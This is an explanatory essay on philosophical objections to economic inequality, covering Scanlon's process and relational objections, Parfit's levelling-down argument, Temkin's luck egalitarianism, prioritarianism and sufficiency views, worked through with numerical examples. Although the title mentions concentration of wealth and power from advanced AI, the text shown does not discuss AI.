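# Intrinsic and instrumental objections to economic inequality, and the concentration of wealth and power from advanced AI

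## What is the difference between objecting to inequality in itself and objecting to its effects?

Economic inequality is the uneven division of income and wealth among people. Many people think it is wrong, some because of its effects, such as rich donors swaying governments and poor children missing chances that rich children get. Others think it is unfair that a few people have so much more than everyone else, whatever the effects. The difference matters for policy because a government might remedy the effects without reducing the inequality. That would satisfy people who object to the effects, but not those who object to the inequality itself.

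In a hypothetical country of a million households, 99% live on $50,000 a year, which buys a good house, reliable health care and decent schools. The other 1% live on $5 million a year. Nobody goes hungry or fears losing their home. One person might object that the rich households surely run the country. Another might object that nobody should have a hundred times what a neighbour has, even if the rich stay out of politics altogether.

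### Measuring the gap

Income is the money a household receives over a period, such as a year, from wages, rents, interest, profits and government payments. Wealth is the value of what the household owns at a given moment (houses, land, shares, savings) minus its debts. A young surgeon with large student loans may have a high income but no wealth.

The usual summary measure for either is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all have the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) lists it among the standard measures. It equals the average gap between every possible pair of people, divided by twice the average income. Where there are only two levels of income, it equals the poorer group's share of the population minus its share of total income. In the imaginary country, the comfortable 99% receive about 49.75% of all income,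 so the Gini coefficient is about 0.49.

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than to workers. It does not measure inequality between people. If the comfortable households live entirely on wages, and the rich ones entirely on profits from companies they own, the capital share is just over half. If every household owned an equal stake in those companies, the capital share would be the same, but each household would receive $50,000 a year in profits. The 99% would then have $100,000 a year including their wages, the formerly rich 1% would have $50,000, and the Gini coefficient would fall to about 0.005.

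### Inequality is not poverty

Nobody in the imaginary country is poor, so an objection to poverty doesn't apply there. People easily confuse objections to poverty with objections to inequality because the remedy is often the same, taking from the rich and giving to the poor. In *When Does Equality Matter?*, the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon compares the case for taxing the rich to feed the hungry with the bank robber Willie Sutton's supposed explanation that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. If the money could come from somewhere else, this reason for taxing the rich would disappear. In an earlier lecture, *The Diversity of Objections to Inequality* (1996), Scanlon says that this humanitarian reason weakens as rich and poor both become better off, even if the gap between them stays the same or grows.

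Economists often argue that an extra dollar adds less to the well-being of someone who already has many, so a more equal spread of income yields more well-being in total. Schmidt and Juijn call this a classic argument in *Inequality and the Long Term Future*. It too favours equality only as a means to greater total well-being.

On Harry Frankfurt's sufficiency view, what matters is that everyone has enough, not that everyone has the same. Attitude surveys by the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research body, show that many members of the public agree. Satz and White (2021), in *What is wrong with inequality?*, reply that how much is enough can depend on what other people have. Adam Smith, for example, thought that a person in his day needed a linen shirt to appear in public without shame. Where neighbours own more, taking part in ordinary life costs more, so even someone who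 holds the sufficiency view may have a reason to care about inequality.

### Imagining the effects away

An instrumental objection to inequality is based on its bad effects, such as political capture or unequal opportunity. An intrinsic objection holds that an unequal distribution is bad or unfair in itself. Someone who would still object if the gap remained but its bad effects were gone holds an intrinsic objection. Huub Brouwer's review of Scanlon's *Why Does Inequality Matter?* uses health as an example. There is strong evidence that income inequality harms the health of people who have less. If doctors could undo that harm without changing incomes, health would no longer be a reason to object to the inequality.

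The same applies to political capture, meaning public decisions that serve the wealthy because of their wealth. Suppose the rich households pay for election campaigns and get the tax laws they want. The country then bans private campaign money, and the ban works so well that a millionaire has no more political influence than a bus driver. The $5 million incomes remain, but anyone who objected only to the political capture no longer has an objection.

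A real ban may never work that well. Wolff (2018), in a review of *Why Does Inequality Matter?*, notes Scanlon's observation that once great fortunes influence politics, it becomes ever harder to do anything about them. The thought experiment is still useful, because it is only meant to show what a person objects to. But if no law can prevent the damage while the gap remains, a person who cares only about the damage has good reason to reduce the gap, so an instrumental objection can still be strong.

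The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, imagines a Divided World whose two halves do not know of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Inequality between the halves therefore cannot cause envy, conflict or subjection. In one version, half the people are at a level of well-being of 100 and half at 200, an average of 150. In the other, everyone is at 140. Anyone who still thinks the unequal version worse *because* it is unequal must hold that inequality is bad in itself. One could reply that inequality is bad in itself, but only between groups in contact with each other. Parfit finds this coherent but implausible, since it would be a strange coincidence if inequality were bad in itself in exactly the cases where it can also do harm.

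Life expectancy is harder to classify, because it can be an effect of unequal incomes or itself the thing that is unequal. Scanlon compares two sets of figures. Men live 74.2 years on average in the United States, 70.4 in China and 37.1 in Malawi. He finds the Malawian figure appalling, but thinks the comparison with richer countries shows only that the early deaths are avoidable. Within the United States, black men in the ten least healthy counties live 61 years on average, and white men in the ten healthiest live 76.4. Here he thinks the difference itself is part of what is wrong. Yet nobody would welcome a new disease that shortened white men's lives, just as nobody would welcome a fall in life expectancy in rich countries. He concludes that people object to the unequal treatment behind the American gap, because public agencies owe health measures and access to medical care to all residents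 but provide them less fully to poor black counties.

Scanlon's figure for life expectancy in Malawi is wrong. Wolff points out that the World Health Organization gives 61 years, and this correction improves the comparison. Men in Malawi live about as long as black men in the unhealthiest American counties. They trail American men in general by about 13 years, while the gap inside the United States is about 15. The match is rough because the figures come from different years. Still, the two cases are now similar enough that neither the low level nor the size of the gap can explain why the American case seems unfair in a further way. If it does seem so, the explanation must lie in how the gap arose and in who owed what to whom. Readers who find the two cases equally unfair have a reason to doubt Scanlon's account.

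### Why two kinds are too few

The complaint about the American counties fits neither definition. It is not about the gap's further effects, and it is not about the gap as such, since it would lapse if the agencies had treated everyone alike and the difference had some innocent cause. Parfit's distinction between two kinds of egalitarian accounts for it. Telic egalitarians (from the Greek for "end") believe that inequality is a bad state of affairs. Deontic egalitarians (from the Greek for "duty") believe that it is unjust, meaning that somebody did wrong in bringing it about. Parfit imagines that we are about to share out some goods equally when the wind scatters them unequally. A telic egalitarian has a reason to collect the goods and share them out again, but a deontic egalitarian may have none, because nobody has done wrong.

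A process objection is a deontic objection that the institutions which produced an inequality cannot be justified to those with less. Answering it requires defending or changing those institutions' rules, and Scanlon has an argument about what such a defence would have to include.

In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (2008), O'Neill argues that Parfit's two views, telic and deontic egalitarianism, leave out the most plausible egalitarians. He breaks them into six claims and accepts only one.

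| Claim | Telic | Deontic | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others | Yes | No | No |
| We should aim for equality for some moral reason other than making the outcome better | No | Yes | No |
| Inequality is bad | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inequality is not bad, but unjust | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian concern covers everyone who ever lives | Yes | No | No |
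| Egalitarian concern covers only inequality that results from wrongdoing | No | Yes | No |

If the fifth claim is right, a telic egalitarian must think it bad that Inca peasants were worse off than people are now. O'Neill replies that we can regret the peasants' suffering without comparing them with ourselves. If the sixth is right, egalitarians need not be concerned about inequality that follows an earthquake or a famine, yet such inequality can still leave some people at the mercy of others.

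O'Neill argues that inequality is bad because of how it affects the way people live together. It stigmatises those at the bottom and weakens their self-respect, lets some people dominate others, makes people servile, and damages fellow feeling. Because these are effects, the view is not intrinsic in Parfit's sense, and O'Neill calls it Non-Intrinsic egalitarianism. Anyone would regret an effect like lung disease whatever they thought about equality, but domination and stigma are themselves failures to live as equals. O'Neill also lists relieving suffering as a reason to reduce inequality, but treats it as a separate, merely humanitarian reason.

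The view depends heavily on a factual claim. O'Neill believes it is a "deep social fact" that people can live as equals only where there are no large differences in their material condition. If that is right, his position calls for much the same redistribution as an intrinsic objection would. But if a society could prevent domination and stigma while keeping its large fortunes, his position would give no reason to redistribute them. Brown (2014), in *What should egalitarians believe if they really are egalitarian?*, also disputes that O'Neill can defend every part of his position without falling back on a telic or deontic view. O'Neill partly concedes this, allowing that his view is telic in a broad sense because it treats certain social relations as valuable in themselves.

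O'Neill's account centres on the relational objection that inequality places some people above others, in power or standing, whether or not further harm follows. Scanlon, following Philip Pettit's work on freedom, notes that people can reasonably object to being under someone's control even if that person never interferes with them. For example, an employer who could ruin a worker but chooses not to still has power over the worker.

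Three changes to the imaginary country would distinguish these critics. If inequality no longer led to political capture or any other harm, a critic with only instrumental objections would be satisfied. If the rules that produced the fortunes were ones the 99% had good reason to accept, the process objection would be met. If no rich household could command or look down on anyone, the relational objection would be met too. Anyone who still objected to the $5 million incomes would hold an intrinsic objection, and would have to answer the charge that it favours levelling down, which means making the better-off worse off without making anyone better off.

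### Scanlon's two societies and six objections

Scanlon describes two societies in which 99% of people have the same tolerable income. The remaining 1% are much richer in one society and much poorer in the other. He remarks that the two may have the same Gini coefficient, but this is possible only if the rich are not very rich. If the poor 1% have no income at all, their society's Gini coefficient is 0.01, and the other society has the same coefficient when its top 1% receive about twice what everyone else does. If they receive a hundred times as much, the coefficient is 0.49. Judged by the Gini coefficient alone, a society that leaves 1% of its people destitute would therefore be almost perfectly equal.

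In the society with the poor minority, Scanlon is troubled by what it would be like to be so much poorer than everyone else. Nobody in the society with the rich minority is in that position. He thinks the inequality there may not matter very much if the rich are a few entertainers and athletes without special power, but that it is a serious problem if they own all the businesses in which others must work, or if their money brings them outsized political influence.

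Scanlon (2018), in *Why Does Inequality Matter?*, sets out six objections. Each belongs mainly to one kind.

1. An institution that owes a benefit to everyone gives more of it to some without good reason, as when a city repaves rich streets more often than poor ones (process).
2. Inequality marks some people as inferior, as caste does and as being much poorer than everyone else can (relational).
3. The rich gain an unacceptable degree of control over the lives of people who have less (relational).
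4. Differences in family wealth make competition for good positions unfair, or deprive poorer children of the chance to develop their abilities (instrumental).
5. Wealth undermines the fairness of political institutions (instrumental).
6. Nobody can justify the institutions that generate unequal incomes and wealth to the people who end up with less (process).

Scanlon's objections don't divide neatly into these two kinds. The fourth and fifth concern inequality's effects on fairness, but Scanlon thinks the poor have reason to want fair treatment even if it never makes them richer. In *The Many Evils of Inequality* (2019), Christian Schemmel doubts whether the third is an objection to inequality at all, since people can resent being controlled without caring about equality. Scanlon calls all six relational, but in a wider sense, because each depends on how an inequality affects, or arises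 from, relations between people.

None of the six is strictly an intrinsic objection. In 1996, Scanlon considered adding one, the idea that a society is morally better simply because its members are equally well off. He found it appealing but less urgent than his other reasons. He also has the impression that many people find the rise in inequality objectionable in itself. They might think that members of a society, as partners in a joint enterprise, start with equal claims to what they produce together, but he doubts that most of them hold such a radical view. They may instead object to the effects of inequality, or believe that executives and financiers make their fortunes by corrupt or illegitimate means. If this guess is right, many people who say that inequality is wrong in itself are making an instrumental or a process objection.

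## Is an unequal distribution bad in itself?

Anyone who still objects to the $5 million incomes once every harmful effect, unjust rule and relation of power is removed thinks the unequal distribution itself is bad. The philosopher Larry Temkin defended this intrinsic objection at length in *Inequality* (1993). In *Egalitarianism Defended* (2003), he says it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own, because it is unfair to them. He thinks equality is one of several things that make an outcome better or worse, and he does not claim that it matters most.

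### Why luck seems unfair

Temkin tells two stories about a miserable man called John. In one, John ignored his own better judgment and deserves the result. In the other, he was out for a stroll when a branch fell on him. Temkin would feel compassion for John either way. But if the money for helping John would otherwise go to a worthy charity, Temkin might help him only in the second story. John is equally miserable in both, so his misery can't explain the difference. Temkin's explanation is that it's unfair for a branch to fall on John when millions of other people go for walks without being hit.

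The example does not show that inequality is bad in itself, because someone could think undeserved misery worse than deserved misery without comparing John with anybody. If branches fell on everyone who went for a walk, John's injury would be just as undeserved. Someone who objects to inequality must also think it matters that other people escaped injury.

Luck egalitarians think distribution matters in itself, and that a fair one reflects people's choices and not their luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished option luck, the result of a gamble someone could have declined, from brute luck, the result of pure chance. If one landowner plants apple trees and another builds a swimming pool, the apple grower ends up richer but owes the pool owner nothing. If both plant apple trees and moths ruin one orchard, the unlucky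 grower has a claim to compensation. Dworkin's test for such a claim is whether people would have insured themselves against the misfortune, given the chance.

Parfit shows how far this reasoning can extend. If manna falls from the sky and some people get more than others, it is hard to see why the lucky should keep the surplus. If people work equally hard on land of unequal fertility, the difference in their harvests is also luck. So are differences in inborn talent, and perhaps even in the ability to make an effort. Most egalitarians accept inequalities that result from free choice, but a few treat bad choices as another kind of bad luck.

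Parfit points out a gap at the end of this argument. If the lucky did nothing to earn their advantages, they have no special claim to keep them, but it doesn't follow that everyone should have the same. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, also deny that the lucky have special claims, but they would give the resources to whoever would benefit most. Luck egalitarians need a further premise, which Temkin defends, that being worse off than others through bad luck is unfair and that this unfairness is bad.

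It is also hard to say which inequalities people are responsible for. A commentary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies finds no defensible argument that picks out all and only the inequalities for which people are not responsible. A doctor who volunteers to treat Ebola patients and catches the disease chose the risk, yet she deserves treatment as much as someone who caught it by accident. Luck egalitarians could reply that she chose the risk but did not deserve the illness. They would then have to explain what people deserve, and Temkin admits that a full answer might require solving the problem of free will.

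### Adding up complaints

In his 1993 book, Temkin says that people who are worse off than others through no fault of their own have a complaint. How bad an inequality is depends on who has a complaint and how large each complaint is. He also shows that different ways of measuring a complaint can give very different answers.

Three ways of measuring inequality rank Scanlon's two societies, one with a poor minority and one with a rich minority, differently. Suppose the first has 99 people with a well-being of 100 and one with 50, while the second has 99 people at 50 and one at 100. The averages are 99.5 and 50.5. Measured against the average, complaints total 49.5 in both societies, because one person is 49.5 below it in the first and 99 people are each 0.5 below it in the second. Measured against the best-off person, complaints total 50 in the first and 4,950 in the second. If only the largest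 single shortfall from the average counts, the first society is 99 times as bad as the second.

A person can be sure that inequality is bad in itself and still not know which of two unequal societies is worse, because there are several ways to measure inequality. Temkin thinks that several of these measures capture something real. His critics see an advantage in views that don't require choosing between them.

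### Levelling down

Suppose Clara has a well-being of 100 and Hugh has 50. Clara then falls ill and drops to 50, while nothing changes for Hugh. If inequality is bad in itself, the outcome is in one way better because the gap has closed, even though neither of them has gained anything. Parfit calls the objection to this implication the Levelling Down Objection. In one of his examples, some people can see and others are blind. Blinding the sighted would make everyone equal, and anyone who thinks that inequality is bad in itself must say that the change would be in one way for the better.

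Taking from the better-off to help the worse-off is a different matter. Parfit imagines that every birth produces twins, one of whom is always blind, and that surgeons can move one eye from the sighted twin to the other. He is inclined to think a policy of doing this would be justified, since it would let all the blind twins see.

Egalitarians usually reply that "better in one respect" does not mean "better overall". Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world where only some people are, but he adds that nobody should blind anyone, because equality is only one of the things that matter.

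A formula can give equality some weight without recommending levelling down. Take two groups of equal size, and score an outcome by its average well-being minus *w* times the gap between the groups, where *w* is the weight on equality. Parfit compares three outcomes: everyone at 100, half at 100 and half at 200, and half at 70 and half at 200. With *w* at 0.4, they score 100, 110 and 83. Someone who uses this formula therefore favors raising half the people to 200 when nobody loses, but opposes it when the other half falls to 70, even though the winners gain more than three times what the losers lose. Any *w* between about 0.27 and 0.5 gives both verdicts.

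By the same formula, with *w* at 0.4, the outcome for Clara and Hugh scores 55 before her illness and 50 after it. Each unit that Clara loses lowers the average by 0.5 but raises the score by only *w* through reduced inequality, so levelling down makes things worse overall as long as *w* is below 0.5. Parfit calls people who accept that levelling down is worse overall Moderate Egalitarians. Strong Egalitarians put more weight on equality and think that an outcome can be worse overall even if it is worse for no one.

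The belief that inequality is bad does not itself keep *w* below 0.5, so moderates have to add that limit and defend it separately. O'Brien (2018), in *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection*, also doubts that it is enough to list equality as one value among several. He argues that the usual reply fails to answer the charge that egalitarians must sometimes think we ought to reduce inequality even when nobody gains.

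Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, makes a different objection to the Moderates. A moral theory can rank every pair of outcomes correctly and still be wrong about why one is better than the other. A theory that counted outcomes as very slightly better for containing more left-handed people would produce few rankings that looked odd, but it would still be a bad theory. For Parfit, the question is whether Clara's illness makes anything better at all.

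### Can something be better if it is better for nobody?

Many people answer no because they accept a general principle, which they seldom state. Temkin calls it the Slogan in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. It leads to a short argument against the intrinsic objection.

1. If a change is better for nobody in any respect, it is not better in any respect.
2. Clara's illness is better for nobody in any respect.
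3. So Clara's illness is not better in any respect, and the gap that it closed was not bad in itself.

An egalitarian could attack step 2 by saying that it is bad for Hugh to be worse off than Clara, even if he never hears of her. Parfit replies that, if this were so, a disaster in America before anyone had crossed the Atlantic would have made people in Europe better off, although nothing in their lives had changed. He thinks this view gets well-being wrong, and Temkin doesn't rely on it.

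Temkin argues against step 1. He imagines an afterlife in which the worst murderers fare better than the kindest saints, although the saints are no worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most people think something is wrong with this outcome, but the Slogan implies that nothing can be, because the outcome is worse for nobody.

The philosopher John Broome replies that it is worse for the saints, because they suffer an injustice. Temkin answers that the saints might live in a separate heaven and know nothing of the murderers, or might know and be glad for them. He also finds it unjust if only murderers exist and they enjoy an eternity fit for saints, though this is hardly bad for the murderers. Broome sees no injustice in that case, because he thinks justice requires only that the wicked fare worse than the good. Temkin objects that people also care whether a punishment is too harsh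 or too light for the crime, whatever anyone else receives.

Temkin takes a second kind of counterexample from Parfit. A generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If they wait, they will have different children, who will live better lives. The wasteful policy is worse for nobody, since the children born under it would not otherwise have existed and their parents enjoy the extra consumption, yet most people think it is the worse policy. Some philosophers therefore revise the Slogan to compare how well people fare in each outcome, whoever those people turn out to be. Temkin grants that this revision deals with the example of the children but says it doesn't help with the saints and murderers.

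These cases seriously weaken step 1, but Parfit denies that the levelling-down objection depends on it. In his view, a person can admit that some outcomes might be better although they benefit nobody, and still be unable to believe that Clara's illness is in any way an improvement. Temkin replies that an "insistent denial hardly constitutes an argument". Temkin is right that without the Slogan there is no proof that the intrinsic objection is false. But a person who sees nothing good in Clara's illness doesn't need the Slogan to say so, any more than Temkin needs a principle to see something wrong in the happy murderers. Parfit himself says that the levelling-down objection has great force but is not decisive.

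### The priority view

Parfit's alternative, the priority view, keeps the concern for Hugh without comparing him with Clara. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. He compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if no one were lower down.

The usual way to write this down is to add up a concave function of people's well-being, meaning one whose curve flattens as well-being rises, such as the square root. Before her illness, Clara's well-being of 100 counts for 10 and Hugh's 50 counts for 7.07, a total of 17.1. Afterwards each counts for 7.07, a total of 14.1. Her illness subtracts 2.9 and adds nothing, so the levelling-down problem doesn't arise. The same gain in well-being still counts for more if it goes to Hugh. Raising him from 50 to 60 adds 0.67, while raising Clara from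 100 to 110 adds 0.49.

The priority view is about well-being, whereas the similar point in economics, that an extra dollar does less good to someone who already has many, is about money. Suppose well-being is the square root of monthly income in dollars. Clara, with a well-being of 100, then has $10,000 a month, and Hugh, with 50, has $2,500. Moving $1,000 from her to him lowers her well-being by 5.1 units and raises his by 9.2. A utilitarian approves because the total rises by about 4. A prioritarian, someone who holds the priority view, approves for that reason and also because units count for more when they go to Hugh, who is worse off.

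Utilitarians and prioritarians can disagree when the worse-off person would benefit less. Parfit uses Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful disability. Moving to the city would get the disabled child special treatment, but moving to the suburbs would benefit the healthy child considerably more than the treatment would benefit the disabled child. A utilitarian parent would choose the suburbs. A prioritarian may choose the city, and an egalitarian may do so to narrow the gap between the children.

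The priority view can also explain a common judgment about Parfit's Divided World, whose halves are out of contact. Many people think it would be better to have everyone at 140 than half at 100 and half at 200. Temkin's explanation is that the gap is unfair. Parfit says that a prioritarian can agree without mentioning the gap, because a gain of 40 to people at 100 may matter more than a loss of 60 to people at 200. That depends on how steeply the weights fall as well-being rises. If each person counts as the square root of their well-being, the unequal world is better, because one person from each half adds up to 24.1 there and 23.7 in the equal world. If each person instead counts as minus one divided by their well-being, a small benefit at 100 weighs four times as much as the same benefit at 200, and the equal world is better. Anyone who prefers the equal world for the sake of the poorer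 half must therefore give them a great deal of priority.

One of Temkin's two objections to this, which he credits to the philosopher Ingmar Persson, is that prioritarians also depart from the idea behind the Slogan. Ten units would be as good for Hugh as for Clara, yet prioritarians consider Hugh's gain the greater improvement. So some of an outcome's value must be separate from its value for anyone. This doesn't commit prioritarians to seeing any good in levelling down, but it means they can't reject Temkin's view merely because he also finds value that is not value for somebody.

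The other complaint is that prioritarians don't care about equality at all. Suppose some people in one society are at 20 and others at 10, while in another some are at 2,000 and others at 1,000. Everyone agrees that the richer society is better overall, but Temkin finds it hard to deny that its inequality is worse, since the gap is 1,000 rather than 10. That is less obvious than he suggests, because the Gini coefficient, which measures gaps relative to the average, is about 0.17 in both societies if the groups are equal in size. But he is right that a prioritarian has no reason to regret the gap on any measure.

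### One person or two

A newer objection concerns risk. Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (2009) that prioritarians overlook the difference between weighing one person's gain against another's loss and weighing a possible gain against a possible loss for the same person.

In Parfit's version of the argument, Tom is badly off, at 10, and Ted is well off, at 80. We can raise Tom by 10 or Ted by 11. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree with prioritarians that we should help Tom. In a second case there is only Tom, who is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. He is unconscious, and we must choose a treatment before we know which it is. One treatment gives him 10 if he is badly off, an expected gain of 5. The other gives him 11 if he is well off, an expected gain of 5.5. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that, leaving other people aside, it would be reasonable to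 choose the larger expected gain, because the risk and the reward both fall to Tom. Prioritarians must treat the two cases alike and choose the first treatment. If the value of well-being is its square root, the first treatment raises expected value by 0.65 and the second by 0.30.

Parfit answers with an intermediate case, in which one of Tom and Ted is at 10 and the other is at 80, but we don't know which. Otsuka agrees that here we should help whoever is badly off. But Tom's chances are the same as when he was alone. One choice gives him 10 more if he is badly off, and the other gives him 11 more if he is well off. Parfit asks why, if Tom could complain about a choice that left him at 10 when Ted was there, he couldn't make the same complaint when Ted was not. Otsuka replies that in the case with two people, someone else has a competing claim. Parfit doesn't see why that should change what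 Tom is owed.

Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, also defends prioritarians, arguing that giving priority to the worse off is a plausible response to the fact that people lead separate lives. Prioritarians may overlook how the parts of a single life are connected, but he doubts that this counts against them when the subject is justice between people. He thinks the objection rests on an intuition that is not decisive.

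The same problem can arise for whole groups. Ord (2015), in *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, shows that prioritarians must sometimes favour an act that increases inequality, lowers total well-being and gives everyone worse prospects. For example, suppose a prioritarian values each person's well-being at its square root. Tom and Ted are equally likely to end up both at 10 or both at 91, so each can expect 50.5. Under an alternative policy, they are both at 80 if things go well, and if things go badly, a coin toss raises one of them from 10 to 30. Each can now expect only 50, and they may end up unequal. Yet the expected sum of square roots rises from 12.7 to 13.3, so the prioritarian prefers the alternative. Parfit's defence of the earlier cases would apply here too, because worse prospects for everyone need not mean a worse result for the people who turn out to need help most. Readers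 who find it absurd to choose something that everyone affected would rationally decline will not accept this defence.

Parfit also uses the method against its inventors, comparing worlds without inequality to separate priority from equality. In one hell, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In another, a billion people each suffer for one minute. The billion suffer more in total, about 1,900 years against 1,500, but Parfit thinks the hell with fifteen people is clearly worse. Prioritarians can explain why, because each of the fifteen is so much worse off. Egalitarians can't explain it by equality, since everyone within each hell fares the same. They could add a separate principle about terrible lives, but it would look a lot like the priority view.

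Otsuka describes two possible people, only one of whom will ever exist, and most readers agree about which outcome for them would be better. According to Harvard University's 2026 summary of the dispute, this seems to favour priority because prioritarians can consider how well off each person would be, while egalitarians seem to have nothing to compare, since the two never exist together. O'Brien (2026) replies in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* that egalitarians can reach the same judgment if they care how people fare compared with those who merely could have existed. But anyone who already found it strange that unknown people across an ocean could make a life unfair will find it stranger that people who never live could do so.

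### Having enough

Frankfurt's 1987 article *Equality as a Moral Ideal* defends the sufficiency view, which holds that all that matters is whether people have enough. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, and there are only forty units. If everyone got an equal share of four, they would all die, while unequal shares could save eight. This is a good argument against always dividing things equally, but Temkin points out that most of Frankfurt's arguments concern money and other resources. Egalitarians care about how well people's lives go, and few think that equal resources matter in themselves, so they need not favor equal shares that would leave everyone dead.

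The philosopher Roger Crisp applied the idea to well-being. He thinks we give priority to worse-off people out of compassion, and that compassion runs out when a life is good enough. In his Beverly Hills case, we can give fine wine either to 10 rich people, raising each person's well-being from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 super-rich people, raising each from 90 to 92. Crisp thinks we should choose the 10,000, and that the rich have no priority over the super-rich.

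Prioritarians can accept giving the wine to the 10,000 super-rich people rather than the 10 rich people. If each person's well-being is valued at its square root, the wine adds 1,048 in total for the super-rich and 1.1 for the rich. Prioritarians disagree with Crisp about how much each person's gain counts. On the square-root view, a rich drinker's gain counts for about 6% more than a super-rich drinker's, and Crisp thinks it should count for no more. Temkin suspects that readers agree with Crisp because they picture film stars who have more money than they can use and whose lives go equally well. The case only tests Crisp's claim if the rich have worse lives than the super-rich.

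Temkin offers a cleaner test. His two daughters, Andrea and Becky, both have excellent lives, but Andrea is a little better off in every way that matters. On their weekly walks, Andrea always finds a $20 bill and Becky never does. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed, so that Becky could find it. He feels no compassion for Becky, because her life is excellent, yet he would still favour her. A prioritarian would do the same, but would give Becky's gain the same weight however well off other people were. Temkin thinks her gain matters more if everyone else is better off than she is, and less if the sisters are the luckiest people alive. Readers who agree with Temkin care about how people compare with one another, while those who would not favour Becky at all are closer to Crisp.

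The other difficulty is deciding how much is enough, and a small change in that threshold can reverse the verdict. The table adds a third outcome for Clara and Hugh, in which she gives up 26 units so that he can gain 24.

| Clara, Hugh | Total | Gap | Sum of square roots | Below 40 | Below 60 | Below 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50 | 150 | 50 | 17.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50, 50 | 100 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
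| 74, 74 | 148 | 0 | 17.2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A utilitarian prefers 100 and 50 to 74 and 74, while a prioritarian who adds up square roots narrowly prefers 74 and 74. For someone who counts how many people lack enough, sharing is pointless if enough means 40, clearly right if it means 60, and harmful if it means 80, because it would then push Clara below the line without lifting Hugh above it. Crisp avoids the last result by giving more weight to people further below the line. But he also gives people below the line absolute priority over those above it, except where the benefits are trivial. If the line is at 60, a modest gain for one person at 58 outweighs large gains for any number of people at 61, which is hard to believe when they are only three units apart.

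### Where the answer makes a difference

In the country where 99% of households live on $50,000 and 1% on $5 million, sharing all income equally would give every household $99,500. If this did not reduce production, egalitarians, prioritarians and utilitarians would all have a reason to want it. Someone who holds the sufficiency view and thinks $50,000 is enough would have none. If instead the fortunes vanished and nobody else gained, only a person with an intrinsic objection to inequality would see anything good in the change, and a Moderate would still call it a loss overall.

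Egalitarians and prioritarians therefore disagree about whether it can matter how one person's life compares with another's when the comparison affects neither of them. No argument so far settles this. The levelling-down objection doesn't refute Temkin, but his example of saints and murderers doesn't show that equality can be good without benefiting anyone. Much of the case for taking from the rich to help the poor doesn't require inequality to be bad in itself, because the priority view supports it, and often utilitarianism does too.

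The intrinsic objection matters most when the poor gain and the rich gain more. If every income doubled, to $100,000 for the poor and $10 million for the rich, a prioritarian would see nothing to regret. Temkin could welcome the change and still think the country had become less fair, because the gap had doubled to $9.9 million.

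## Can inequality be wrong because of how it arose or the relationships it creates?

Someone who sees nothing wrong with the gap between rich and poor in itself might still object to the imaginary country in two ways. They might make a process objection about entitlement, questioning what justifies rules that give some households a hundred times as much as others. They might also make a relational objection about power, because a household with $5 million a year can get its neighbours to do things that they can't get it to do.

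### What could justify the rules?

Scanlon distinguishes the point of view of people living under a set of institutions, such as the laws of property, contract and tax, from that of someone judging whether those institutions are defensible. People living under the rules are entitled to whatever the rules give them. Taxing the rich looks like theft to anyone who takes existing incomes for granted, and Scanlon remarks that Robin Hood was a robber. But someone judging the rules can't appeal to those entitlements, because the dispute is about whether the rules should create them. A defence of large inequalities therefore has to start from something that holds before there are any rules, usually desert or natural property rights, and Scanlon rejects both.

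The economist Gregory Mankiw argues that people deserve their marginal product, which is the amount by which output would fall if they withdrew their work. Scanlon replies that this amount need not match what a person has contributed. Suppose two movers are paid $100 to carry a piano that neither could lift alone. The job would earn nothing without either of them, so each has a marginal product of $100, and together they would deserve $200 for a $100 job. Mises Wire's *Why Care about Inequality?*, a libertarian review of Scanlon's book, accuses him of assuming that only certain kinds of labour really produce anything. That objection may apply to Scanlon's own example, in which one person coordinates the work of others, but it doesn't apply to the movers, who do the same kind of work.

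In a competitive market with many workers, marginal products can add up to exactly the total output, but they still depend on scarcity. A surgeon's marginal product falls when medical schools train more surgeons, even if she operates as well as before. In a passage that Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* reprints, Scanlon says that scarcity is no basis for desert, but that an institution that pays more for scarce talents may still be justifiable, perhaps because it is efficient.

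Scanlon thinks that almost all desert depends on institutions, much as a runner deserves a medal only because there is a race with rules. He thinks talent can deserve admiration without any institution, but not money. Brouwer complains that Scanlon hardly considers the view that people deserve rewards only for what they control, such as their effort. That view might justify some inequality, but probably not the incomes in the imaginary country. If a bus driver works 40 hours a week, someone who deserved a hundred times as much for effort alone would have to put in the equivalent of 4,000 hours of work in a 168-hour week.

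Defenders of natural property rights say that people own their labour and what they earn with it, regardless of the law. Scanlon answers that they confuse property rights with the interests those rights protect. People need secure control over the things they live on and the freedom to choose their work and to trade, but none of this requires freedom from tax. A family must be able to sell its house and move, but a tax on the profit prevents that only if it is high enough to make selling pointless.

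Property also keeps people out. If one person owns a field, everyone else has to stay off it, and Scanlon thinks they need a good reason to accept this. The best reason is that the whole system of property benefits them too. Wolff argues that if ownership becomes so concentrated that some people can't find a home, the system loses this justification, and may need redistribution or a basic income to protect it from justified criticism.

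### The difference principle

If desert and natural rights cannot justify inequality, only its benefits and the protection of liberty can. Scanlon, as quoted in Mises Wire, holds that institutions may generate significant inequalities only if eliminating them would infringe important personal liberties, or if the economy needs them to function "in a way that benefits all". He thinks the pay of American chief executives fails this test because the evidence does not show that it brings the promised efficiency. He also thinks it unfair that workers alone bear the burden when firms hire and fire to keep up with changing markets, even if everyone gains from the flexibility.

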